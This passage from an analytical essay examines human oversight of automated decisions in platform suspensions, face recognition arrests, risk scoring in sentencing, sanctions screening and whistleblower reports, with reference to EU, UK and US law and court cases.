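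This law lets software suspend the account and requires human involvement only if the user complains, whereas the directive requires it before the suspension. Later review may be reasonable for someone who has posted a pirated film, since large platforms handle enormous numbers of posts and most removals don't take away anyone's livelihood. It suits the clothes seller much less well, because the Act requires a "timely" decision on her complaint but doesn't set a number of days. The word "supervision" is also vague. One employee might supervise a program that drafts thousands of replies, and the quality of her work would matter as much as it did in Kraków.

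### Would a short block be enough?

Platforms have a serious argument for acting quickly. *FareShare* (2025) describes common reasons for deactivating Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States, including passengers' complaints of harassment and drunk driving, problems with licences or background checks, and possible duplicate accounts.

Suppose a passenger reports at 11 p.m. that her driver, Tomas, smells of alcohol. If the platform waits until morning for a reviewer, Tomas could drive several more people home, and if he is drunk, he could kill someone. Most people would want the platform to block him at once, even though the complaint may be mistaken or malicious, in which case he would wrongly lose part of a night's pay.

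The argument is much weaker for the practices that led to the fine. A driver who takes needless detours costs passengers money, which the platform can refund while it investigates. Low ratings build up over many journeys, so the platform has time to warn the driver and have someone read the comments. It is hard to see why software must close an account the moment its average rating falls below a threshold.

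For urgent complaints, a provisional block of a few hours would protect passengers about as well as an indefinite one. The platform could tell Tomas what the passenger alleged, hear from him, and have a person lift or extend the block before his next shift. If it cleared him, it could pay him for the hours he had lost. Having to pay would also give it a reason to review cases promptly. Without a fixed limit, Tomas might wait two weeks for a review and lose €1,800, if he earns €150 a day and works six days a week.

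Even this arrangement would probably violate the directive if software imposed the block, because the rule on suspensions has no exception for emergencies or short periods. Under the GDPR, a platform might argue that losing a few hours' work is not a significant effect, but the Dutch decision on temporary blocks makes that argument risky.

A platform could avoid the problem by keeping someone on duty. At 11 p.m., that employee would only have to decide whether the complaint against Tomas was specific and serious enough to stop him working until somebody could find out whether he had been drinking. If a platform received 600 such complaints a day and each took five minutes, it would need 50 hours of work a day, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. Large platforms can afford that. A small delivery firm might find it harder to staff the night shift, and I think legislators could reasonably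 allow such a firm to use a strictly limited automatic block for threats to physical safety.

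## What must officers and judges do before acting on a match or a risk score?

A police officer who acts on a wrong match can put an innocent person in jail, and a judge who trusts a bad risk score can keep someone in jail too long. In a 2022 case about airline passengers, the EU's Court of Justice gave detailed rules for checking matches.

### Five wrong flags out of six

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking data to a passenger information unit in each country. The unit's software compares the bookings with police databases and with patterns the unit chose in advance as signs of terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review every positive match before passing it to the police or another authority. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of this system, and the country's constitutional court asked whether the directive itself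 was valid.

In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading. In 2018 and 2019, review found that at least five in six of the people flagged were wrong matches. Because there were so many false positives, the court reasoned that the system is a suitable way to fight terrorism only if the human review works properly. The case for screening everyone therefore depends on this review, which also protects individual passengers.

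The same figure shows how accurate the reviewers have to be. Suppose the software flags 600 passengers, 100 of them correctly. Staff who keep all 100 and clear 90% of the other 500 still send the police 50 innocent people, a third of the names on their list. The official error figure would not include those 50, because it counts only the mistakes that reviewers caught.

The court did not leave reviewers to rely on instinct:

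- The unit must give them clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a passenger may really be involved in a relevant crime, and whether the software has discriminated.
- They may forward a match only if their review leaves a reasonable suspicion.
- The unit must document each review so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- Authorities that receive a case must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. Like Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the passenger rules forbid them to take an adverse decision on the software's result alone.

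The patterns must also include facts in a passenger's favour, and the unit must keep revising the patterns to reduce false positives. If a passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the patterns. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

The court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give them, without human review. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and a reviewer who cannot find out why the software picked a passenger has little to check. A unit might train a model and then freeze it so that its criteria no longer change. That would meet the requirement for pre-determined criteria, but a frozen model can be just as opaque, so the court's concern about meaningful review would remain.

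### Why a resemblance is weak evidence

An officer who wants to identify a face in a security video starts with a still image. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares it with every photograph in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the closest candidates in order, and an examiner picks one or rejects them all. Software set to return 20 candidates will return 20 even when the person in the video is not in the database.

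If the database holds a million photographs and the software gives a high score to one stranger in 100,000, about ten strangers will score highly, and the top one may look very like the culprit. An officer who compares the two pictures and sees a strong resemblance has learned very little, because the software selected that person for his resemblance.

A witness who picks out a suspect found by face search may add little evidence against him. For example, a witness might always pick someone from a set of six photographs, and pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is there. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the other five has a one in six chance of being picked, so her picking the suspect is 3.6 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. But a suspect found by face search may be the only close lookalike in the set. If she would pick an innocent lookalike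 half the time, her choice is only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

An honest, careful witness can still make this mistake. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls such a lineup "rigged" and traces every wrongful arrest from the technology in Detroit to a lineup of this kind. A witness who already knew the culprit, or who remembers a tattoo that the camera missed, would add information the software did not have.

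### Robert Williams and Detroit's new rules

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. A face search had linked a poor image from the shop's video to his driver's licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had seen the theft only on video, so she was repeating the software's comparison.

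Williams sued, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its practices. The city did not admit liability.

The new rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. They restrict each step of an investigation:

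1. Officers may request a search only for certain violent crimes or a serious home invasion. An examiner must refuse an image that is too poor to use. Police could not run a search for a shop theft like the one Williams was accused of.
2. If the examiner finds a candidate, a second examiner and a supervisor must agree before the detective gets the name.
3. A written report must warn that the result is only a lead, and that it will always be wrong if the culprit's photograph is not in the database. The report must describe flaws in the original image and any changes the examiner made to it. The detective must attach the report to any request for a warrant.
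4. Police need an independent and reliable reason to put the person in a lineup. They may show a photo lineup only to an actual eyewitness, may not use the photograph that the search produced, and may not tell the witness about the search.
5. Even a face match and a lineup identification together are not enough for an arrest. Detectives need further independent evidence, such as DNA or phone data.

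The report must also state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. The rules do not explain why, but the number could help in judging the match. If the database holds five other photographs of the same man and the software ranked none of them highly, that is evidence against the match.

The extra examiner and the supervisor may catch a careless comparison, but even if three people agree that two faces look alike, the resemblance is still only one piece of evidence. The last rule probably protects innocent people best, because it makes the detective look for evidence that a chance resemblance could not have produced. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, as guessing that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. That figure is not a measurement, but it does not support arresting people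 on a match alone.

### What American judges have accepted

Detroit's new rules require more of police than the constitution does, in one federal judge's view. Porcha Woodruff became a suspect in a carjacking because of a face search of petrol station video. Police put her photograph in a lineup, and the victim picked her. In a brief supporting her, ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the claim against the officer who had prepared the warrant. According to Michigan Public, she held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the level of evidence required for an arrest. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal. Under the new rules, Detroit police could not have requested a warrant based only on the match and the lineup.

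A federal judge in Kentucky, Chad Meredith, took a firmer line on 6 November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and the detective allegedly had nothing to corroborate the face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects American officials from being sued. He saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case is undecided.

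The two rulings are compatible, so an officer could follow both and still arrest the wrong person. This could happen if a lineup built around a lookalike counts as the corroboration that the Kentucky ruling requires. To prevent this, courts would need to ask whether the second piece of evidence is independent of the first.

An Ohio murder case shows that human inference can be the weakest step in using a match. Police had video of the killing and separate video of a man who they thought fitted the killer's description. Clearview, a commercial face recognition product, matched the second man to Qeyeon Tolbert, and police got a warrant to search his girlfriend's home. The judge excluded the match and the evidence from the home search, according to Futurism's *Panopticon Problems*. Clearview may well have named the right man in the second video, but the detective inferred that he was also the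 man in the first. After the state appealed against the ruling, NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, argued in a brief that the warrant application presented this inference as fact.

Wrongful arrests have continued. US Marshals arrested a woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Robert Dillon, of Florida, sued three police agencies in June 2026 over his arrest for a crime in a city he had never visited, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In September, Payne (2026) reported in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that an arrest by Jacksonville officers had cost another innocent man $45,000.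 The outcome of a suit against police in Reno, Nevada, depends on whether the department trained its officers properly, according to Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* counts Dillon among 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested after a face search in the United States. The true number is probably higher, since a suspect may never learn that a face search led police to him. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to arrests. The cases do suggest a simple precaution, which is to check where a suspect was at the time of the crime before arresting him. Detectives could often do this, sometimes from records that would not alert him. Osorio could show that he was not at the bank, and Dillon says he had never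 been to the city in question.

### Why a human check did not settle the equality question

South Wales Police used live face recognition, in which cameras scan a crowd and software compares each face with a watchlist. Two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force after it used the system near him in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018.

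The claimant in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) won partly because of the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The lower court had been impressed by the "human failsafe", but the Court of Appeal thought it did not answer the complaint. A public body must find out and consider these effects when it adopts a policy, and a sound decision about one match cannot make up for a failure to do so. The court added that people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces, and that judges warn juries about this.

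A simple example supports the court's view. Suppose the cameras scan 100,000 innocent people from each of two ethnic groups, and the software wrongly flags 10 from the first group and 30 from the second. If officers catch 80% of the mistakes in both groups, they will still stop two innocent people from the first group and six from the second. They have prevented 32 wrongful stops, but the second group still suffers three times as many as the first. An officer who sees one face at a time is unlikely to notice this disparity.

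There was no evidence that the Welsh system was biased in this way, but the court objected that the force had never tried to find out. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data because they were commercially sensitive, and the judges accepted that this might be understandable. But the force could not hand its legal duty to a supplier, and calling the project a trial did not excuse it. A force could have tested the software's error rates on faces from different groups without seeing the training data, although the judgment did not prescribe a method.

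### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act legally requires a practice like the Welsh one for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates.

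This requirement is more specific than the Act's general duties on human oversight, but it has a large exception. EU or national law can remove it for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to arrest or detention. A country that used the exception fully would not require a second person to confirm a match at a police station, but would still require one at a stadium that identifies banned fans.

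The word "separately" also allows a weak check. The Act's preamble allows the person who operates the system to be one of the two, and suggests that automatic logs of both verifications may be enough. The rule does not expressly stop the second person from seeing the first person's answer. Both might also compare the same two photographs and make the same mistake, as in Detroit. Police who search for a suspect in recorded footage also may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, which should push them to find other evidence.

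Legislators postponed the start of the two-person rule from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then may have until August 2030 to comply. The Act's restrictions on live identification by police in public places have applied since 2 February 2025. They prohibit it except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and even then police may not make an adverse legal decision based solely on a match.

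### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has also prohibited systems that assess or predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. A police force could not, for example, use AI to name likely burglars from their ages, addresses and debts alone. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. If a witness has named a man and his van was outside the burgled house, detectives may use software to help search his phone records.

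On the wording of the ban, "solely" describes the information behind the prediction, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to whether a human took part in the decision. An officer's signature on a list of likely burglars would therefore not make the list lawful. The officer would need facts that connect a particular person to a crime.

The ban is narrow. It covers predictions about people, so police are generally still free to predict which streets will have burglaries, even though the residents may then face more stops. Tools that estimate whether someone will reoffend are also allowed if they use more than a profile, but the Act regulates them as high-risk. Suppliers and police may disagree about how much information beyond a profile a tool must use to fall outside the ban.

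### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked the car to a drive-by shooting, but Loomis denied taking part. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a defendant's record and an interview to estimate how likely he is to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk, and the judge mentioned this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

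In *State v Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge his risk score because the company behind the program kept its weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, noting that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court held that a judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison an offender or for how long. Nor may the score be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must explain the other factors that support the sentence.

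The court required every report containing these scores to warn judges that:

- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the score;
- the score describes how groups of similar people have behaved, and cannot single out a particular person who will reoffend;
- some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it on Wisconsin's population;
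- its makers developed it to help prison authorities with decisions such as treatment and supervision, and did not design it for sentencing.

These are good reasons for caution, but a judge cannot tell from them how cautious to be. An unsigned 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that the warnings do not indicate how strong the criticisms are and give judges no way to evaluate the tool. A judge who learns that "some studies" have raised questions cannot work out whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it. Wisconsin Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that her own court had struggled to understand COMPAS.

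The duty to give independent reasons helps less than it seems to, because a judge who has seen a "high risk" score can usually find something in the defendant's record to support a longer sentence. The judge may also believe that the score made no difference, and only experiments can show how often that belief is wrong.

A detective can check a face match against phone records or an alibi, but a judge can't check a prediction about what a defendant will do after release in the same way. She can only check how well the program predicted the behaviour of earlier defendants. If she were told that 40% of the people with the highest scores reoffended within two years, she would know that most did not, which is far more useful than a general warning. The state could collect those figures without the company revealing how it calculates the scores. A court could also let a defence expert examine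 the calculation under a confidentiality order, as courts do with trade secrets in other cases.

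## What happens to people wrongly matched to a sanctions list?

Innocent people lose payments, accounts and purchases because they share a name with somebody on a sanctions list, even though a bank employee who finds the match can check whether the customer is the person listed. A judge can't check a risk score in the same way, because it predicts what the defendant will do in future.

A careful reviewer at a bank can protect people who are wrongly matched to a sanctions list, but not people whom a government has listed without justification. Suppose a government lists an arms dealer, and a bank freezes the account of a dentist with the same name. The bank can correct that mistake by comparing the two men's details. If the arms dealer says he never sold any arms, the bank can't help him, because it has identified him correctly and must obey the listing until the government or a court removes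 him from the list.

### From a name to a frozen account

The bank or its software supplier loads the list into a screening system. The system puts the names into a common form, which may involve converting Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, changing everything to capitals, and removing accents and titles. It then compares each customer with each listed person and calculates a similarity score.

One simple method counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn one name into the other:

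similarity = 1 − (changes ÷ length of the longer name)

"Yury Malinov" differs by one letter from "Yuri Malinov", and both have 12 characters including the space, so they are 92% similar. "Yuri Malinkov", a different surname, also scores 92%. If the list gives the arms dealer's name as "Yuri Petrovich Malinov", a customer who leaves out the middle name scores only 55%, even if he is the arms dealer. Commercial systems can use better methods, such as comparing how names sound, but no score based on names alone can reliably distinguish another spelling of the same person's name from a different person's name.

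When the score reaches the bank's chosen threshold, the system produces an alert. An analyst compares the customer's details with the list entry and either closes the alert as a false positive or escalates it to a specialist team. If the team confirms the match, the bank must freeze the customer's money and report it to the authorities.

Banks also screen payments and may hold one until someone has resolved the alert. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA (2026), reported in *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* that about 47% of firms resolved payment alerts within one working day on average, but around a fifth took three to five days, long enough that the dentist could miss his rent.

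### What a date of birth adds

Suppose 500 innocent people share a sanctioned arms dealer's name. If all 501 were customers of one bank, matching on names alone would produce 501 alerts, and only one would be correct. If the arms dealer banked elsewhere, the bank would get 500 alerts, all of them false.

More realistically, the bank might have 50 of the innocent namesakes as customers, and a 1% chance of having the arms dealer as a customer too. The table shows how much checking the date of birth helps if the namesakes' dates of birth are spread evenly across 50 years.

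| The bank matches on | Innocent customers it would expect to flag | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 50 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Name and year of birth | 1 | About 1 in 100 |
| Name and full date of birth | 0.003 | Nearly 4 in 5 |

A full date of birth turns an almost worthless match into a fairly strong one, but enough doubt remains that an analyst should check the place of birth or passport number before freezing anything.

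The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, maintains the main American sanctions list. Under OFAC's steps for checking a match, a customer who shares only a surname with a listed person is not a valid match. If more of the name agrees, the business should compare the whole entry with what it knows about the customer, and get more information if much is missing. In *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?*, OFAC calls human intervention "critical" when software flags people who are not sanctions targets. It recommends that a business discuss an inexact match with OFAC before blocking a transaction, unless the business has other information that the customer is the target.

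The comparison depends on the bank's own records. The FCA found that some firms had missing or incomplete dates of birth in their customer records, and that others had entered placeholder dates. A missing date leaves the analyst with little more than a name. A placeholder could be worse, because the analyst might clear the real arms dealer because the dates differ.

### Sergio Ramirez and the car dealer

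On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife were buying a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. They had negotiated a price when the dealer ran a credit check. The report on Ramirez from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, carried an alert that his name matched one in OFAC's database. A salesman told him that he was on a "terrorist list" and that Nissan would not sell him the car, so his wife had to buy it in her own name.

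Justice Kavanaugh (2021) wrote in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* that TransUnion's product used software to compare only the customer's first and last names with those on OFAC's list. Thousands of law-abiding Americans share both names with someone on the list.

A human made the final decision, since the salesman could have sold Ramirez the car. But the alert was frightening and gave him little information to judge it by, and American law generally forbids business with anyone on the list. He risked trouble by selling the car, while by refusing he risked only a sale, which he didn't lose in the end. This resembles the SCHUFA case, where one company produced a score and another acted on it.

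TransUnion also made the mistake harder to understand. When Ramirez asked for his file, the company sent a copy that did not mention the alert. A separate letter told him he was a potential match, but it did not include the summary of his rights that he said the law required. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a holiday in Mexico.

OFAC had raised concerns about such products with TransUnion in an October 2010 letter, four months before Ramirez tried to buy his car, according to the court record on SCOTUSblog (2021).

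Ramirez brought a class action on behalf of all 8,185 people who had received a similar letter from TransUnion between 1 January and 26 July 2011. A jury awarded them $60 million, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, and an appeals court approved a reduced award of about $40 million.

The Supreme Court overturned that judgment in June 2021 by five votes to four. People can claim damages in federal court only if they have suffered a "concrete" harm, and the majority looked for a kind of harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Damage to reputation qualifies only if someone else learns of the accusation. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 members of the class to other businesses during those months, so they could sue over its careless matching. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. Only Ramirez could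 sue over the confusing letters.

Justice Thomas dissented, joined by three other justices. SCOTUSblog reported his objection that the majority had denied people a remedy for wrongs that Congress thought deserved one.

The majority was right that an alert nobody has seen does not stop anyone from buying a car, but it can stop them the next time they apply for credit, and the ruling weakens the company's incentive to remove it before then. The ruling also makes compensation depend on whether a third party received the alert, which the person may not know. A settlement that received final approval in December 2022 covered people whose alerts TransUnion admitted sending to a third party. Others had to submit a claim and show that their alerts had been sent, according to ACA International, a trade association. Someone whom a landlord had turned down without explanation might not know that the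 landlord had seen an alert.

### The listed man whom a British bank missed

Banks have good reason to fear the opposite mistake of missing a real match. On 6 February 2023, a man on the UK's sanctions list opened an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. Financial Reporter's *Bank of Scotland fined £160,000 for breaching UK's Russia sanctions* names him as Ovsyannikov, whom President Putin had appointed governor of Sevastopol after Russia annexed Crimea.

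He used a genuine British passport that spelled his name differently from the list. The forename had one different letter and one extra letter, the surname had one different letter, and the middle name was missing. The bank's screening system produced no alert. Such spelling differences are common when people write Russian names in English, according to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) by the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the British Treasury that enforces financial sanctions.

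The bank separately screened for "politically exposed persons", such as senior officials, using a commercial list that contained the passport spelling. That system flagged the customer on 7 February, but nobody began a review until 20 February. The reviewer searched for news about him and discovered that he had been under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had removed him from their lists, when only the EU had.

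The bank had not explicitly told its reviewers to send every possible sanctions connection to the specialist team, and this one was not sent. Over the next four days, £75,000 arrived in the account. The bank identified its customer on 24 February, during an investigation of a related account.

OFSI fined Bank of Scotland £160,000, reduced from £320,000 because the bank's parent company reported the breach voluntarily. Liability was strict, so OFSI did not have to prove that the bank knew it was dealing with a listed person. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) warns other firms that "automation is not a safety net" and urges them to make sure staff know when and how to escalate a concern, and to whom.

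The FCA's tests suggest that other firms could make the same mistake. When the tests used exact names from the UK list, 90% of the alerts correctly identified the listed person or organisation. When they used slightly altered names, 75% did. In some systems, a title such as "Dr" lowered the score enough to prevent an alert. Others excluded one-word names by default, or failed to produce an alert when a name was too long for the field. Several firms had to ask their suppliers what had caused these failures.

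A bank could respond to the risk of a fine by lowering its threshold. If this raised its alerts from 2,000 to 20,000 and caught one more listed customer, analysts would need another 3,000 hours at ten minutes an alert, and thousands more innocent people might have their payments held. Adding known alternative spellings to the list, as OFSI suggests, is more precise. It would catch the listed man under his passport name without lowering the threshold for everybody else, although each new spelling might also match somebody innocent.

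Even without a lower threshold, true matches are rare. The FCA reports that among firms that screened automatically or repeatedly, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022. Poor screening may have missed some listed customers, but an analyst at one of these firms could still work for years without seeing a match she should confirm.

Time pressure makes an analyst's job harder. In one case the FCA describes, analysts at a bank skipped compulsory escalation steps to meet internal targets. They missed a connection to a sanctioned shipowner, and the bank processed salary payments for work on the owner's vessels.

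### Letting software close the alert

Because so many alerts are false, a bank has reason to let software close some of them. One method is a "false hit list". After an analyst clears the dentist, the bank records that he is not the arms dealer, and its system suppresses the same alert in future. Without this record, the bank might stop his payments every month for the same reason.

An institution that relies on an old clearance can also miss a new problem. BCLP's *New OFSI Decision Gives Best Guidance Yet on Sanctions Due Diligence* (2026) describes an American institution that put a sanctioned customer on its false hit list because a government licence allowed their transactions. The institution left the customer on the list after the licence expired and kept doing business with them.

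After that case, OFAC (2015) issued guidance that accepts false hit lists as a legitimate method but recommends that institutions review them regularly and amend them when sanctions rules change. A new or altered entry on the government's list should produce a new alert even if it resembles an old false match. For example, if OFAC later listed a second Yuri Malinov who was a dentist in Leeds, the first clearance should not prevent a new alert. A change in a customer's address, business or date of birth should also lead to a review.

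Software can also close alerts that no analyst has seen. A rule might close every alert where the customer's date of birth differs from the listed person's. That rule is easy to understand, but it could close a true match if the bank held a placeholder date or the customer used false papers. A model trained on analysts' past decisions could use more details, but it would have very few true matches to learn from and would also learn from any that analysts had wrongly closed.

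OFAC's guidance on false hit lists does not settle how much a bank may rely on such a model, and the FCA's 2026 review does not discuss closing alerts without an analyst. The FCA expects firms to test their screening systems and understand how a supplier's software works. It also praises firms that record the reasons for their decisions and check the quality of alert handling. A British bank that closes alerts automatically would be wise to do all of this, since it could still face a penalty if the software closed an alert about a person who was on the list.

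Automatically closing the alert is best for the dentist, because he gets his money without waiting for anyone. The danger is that the software could miss the arms dealer. If software confirmed matches and froze accounts by itself, the dentist would be at risk instead. I think banks should keep a person involved in that step, even if they automate much of the rest.

### Article 76(5) of the EU's money laundering rules

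The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will give bank customers more specific protection from 10 July 2027. It mainly concerns money laundering, but it also requires firms to guard against the evasion of financial sanctions. Article 76(5) allows banks and other covered firms to make decisions using automated processes or AI on three conditions:

- The system may use only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence, the checks on who its customers are and what they do.
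- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.
- The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

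Human intervention is required here even if the customer doesn't request it, whereas under the GDPR the customer has to ask for it after an automated decision. If an EU bank wanted to close the dentist's account, somebody would have to consider the match even if he never complained. The article does not expressly require this before the closure takes effect, but a review weeks later would do little to ensure that the decision was accurate.

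The rule helps him less if the bank only holds one of his payments. An "occasional transaction" takes place outside a continuing relationship, so a payment from an existing account does not normally count as one, and a short hold does not end the relationship. He might have to argue under Article 22 of the GDPR that the hold affected him significantly. Article 76(5) also does not mention freezing a listed person's money, which is a duty under separate sanctions laws.

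It also does not mention closing alerts. An EU bank could therefore argue that software may dismiss an alert on an account holder's payment without human intervention. A money transfer shop would have a weaker argument for a new walk-in customer sending cash abroad, because dismissing the alert could amount to deciding to carry out an occasional transaction. There is no obvious reason to require human intervention in only one of these cases.

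The second condition also covers favourable decisions. A bank whose app opens accounts in five minutes would apparently need meaningful human intervention in each approval, although most applicants just want the account. Banks could be tempted to employ people merely to click "approve", and supervisors would then have to decide whether that counted as meaningful intervention.

Under another provision, banks may share some information through formal partnerships, but they may share information generated by AI or other algorithms only if those processes had adequate human oversight. Without that safeguard, one bank's false match could lead several others to treat the dentist as a suspect.

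The exception for suspicious activity reports could still leave the dentist confused. Banks send these reports confidentially to a national financial intelligence unit, and telling the customer might warn a real criminal. If the bank mistakes the dentist for the arms dealer, reports him and closes his account, the closure still requires human intervention, and he can ask the reason for it. But he has no right under Article 76(5) to an explanation of the report, and the bank may be reluctant to say anything that reveals it. If it tells him only that he no longer meets its requirements, he won't know that his date of birth could clear him.

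## How much of a whistleblower's report may be handled by software?

A bank keeps a suspicious activity report secret to avoid warning a criminal. A company has another reason to keep a whistleblower's report secret, since she may lose her job if her manager finds out.

In a hypothetical case, Ines, an engineer at a firm that makes lifts, reports that her manager, Paul, signs certificates for brake tests that nobody has carried out. If the firm handles her report badly, it may reveal her identity, or ignore her and leave people riding in unsafe lifts. Paul is also at risk, because Ines may have misunderstood what she saw. He may have done the tests himself on a Sunday, and an accusation of faking them could still end his career.

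*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Famous cases may be worse than ordinary ones, so these figures aren't the odds for someone like Ines, but they show why she might hesitate.

### The duties in the Whistleblower Directive

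The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public procurement and money laundering. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel for reports. They may pay an outside firm to run it, but the same safeguards apply. When Ines uses the channel, her employer must:

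- acknowledge her report within seven days;
- give an impartial person or department the job of following it up diligently and staying in touch with her;
- tell her within three months of the acknowledgement what it has done or plans to do, and why;
- keep her identity, and anything from which somebody could deduce it, from everyone except authorised staff, unless she explicitly agrees or the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case.

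Paul keeps the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and the right to see his file. These rights can conflict with Ines's, because the file may contain clues to who reported him. The directive allows her identity to be disclosed where the law requires it to protect his defence, but she should normally be warned first.

The directive's articles don't mention AI, and they neither allow nor forbid the use of software to handle reports, so a firm has to work out which parts of each duty a human must do. The directive assigns follow-up to a "person or department". A program is neither, which suggests that a human must be responsible for the follow-up, but a department can use tools. The GDPR, including its restrictions on solely automated decisions, also applies to the personal data in a report.

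### From translation to a finding of guilt

Software can easily send the acknowledgement, but a public authority still needs some judgment, because it may choose not to reply if it reasonably believes that doing so would risk exposing the reporter's identity. An instant email to Ines's work address could create that risk.

Software may also translate and summarise a report if the original stays with the translation or summary. If Ines writes in Portuguese that Paul signs certificates before the tests, and the translation says he signs them without any tests, the accusation becomes much more serious. The directive lets someone who reports by telephone check, correct and sign any transcript or minutes. It does not give her the same right over a translation or summary, but a firm would be sensible to offer it. The firm should also choose the software carefully, because an employee who pastes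 the report into a public chatbot may be disclosing Ines's identity to a company that has no authority to receive it.

Whether software may rank reports is a harder question. National law may allow public authorities to deal with serious breaches first when they receive many reports, but the deadline for feedback, three months or six in justified cases, still applies to the rest. So a ranking can set the order in which staff read reports, but they must still read all of them. The directive has no equivalent rule for companies, although a company that reads every report in time would probably not be at fault for starting with the most serious ones.

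Closing a report counts as follow-up under the directive, so it is a job for the impartial person or department. If national law permits, an authority may close a report about a clearly minor breach, but only after duly assessing it. It may also close a repetitive report that adds no meaningful new information. In both cases it must give the whistleblower its reasons. Software that compares wording might help to find repeats, but it could also miss new evidence. Suppose eleven people have complained about Paul, and a twelfth sends almost the same text with a photograph of a certificate dated before the lift was built. A program that compares only the text would mark the twelfth report as a duplicate.

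Making a finding against Paul is the task least suited to software. AI could search thousands of emails and compare his certificates with door records. If he signed 14 certificates on a day with no record of him entering the test hall, the investigator has a strong lead. But Paul may have walked in behind a colleague, and his right to be heard means little unless someone can change the finding in response to what he says. If the firm dismissed him based solely on the software's output, it would need one of the GDPR's exceptions. A manager's signature would remove that need only if she was meaningfully involved in the decision.

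The same search could expose Ines. If an investigator looks up who opened the certificate files last month, her name may be at the top of the list.

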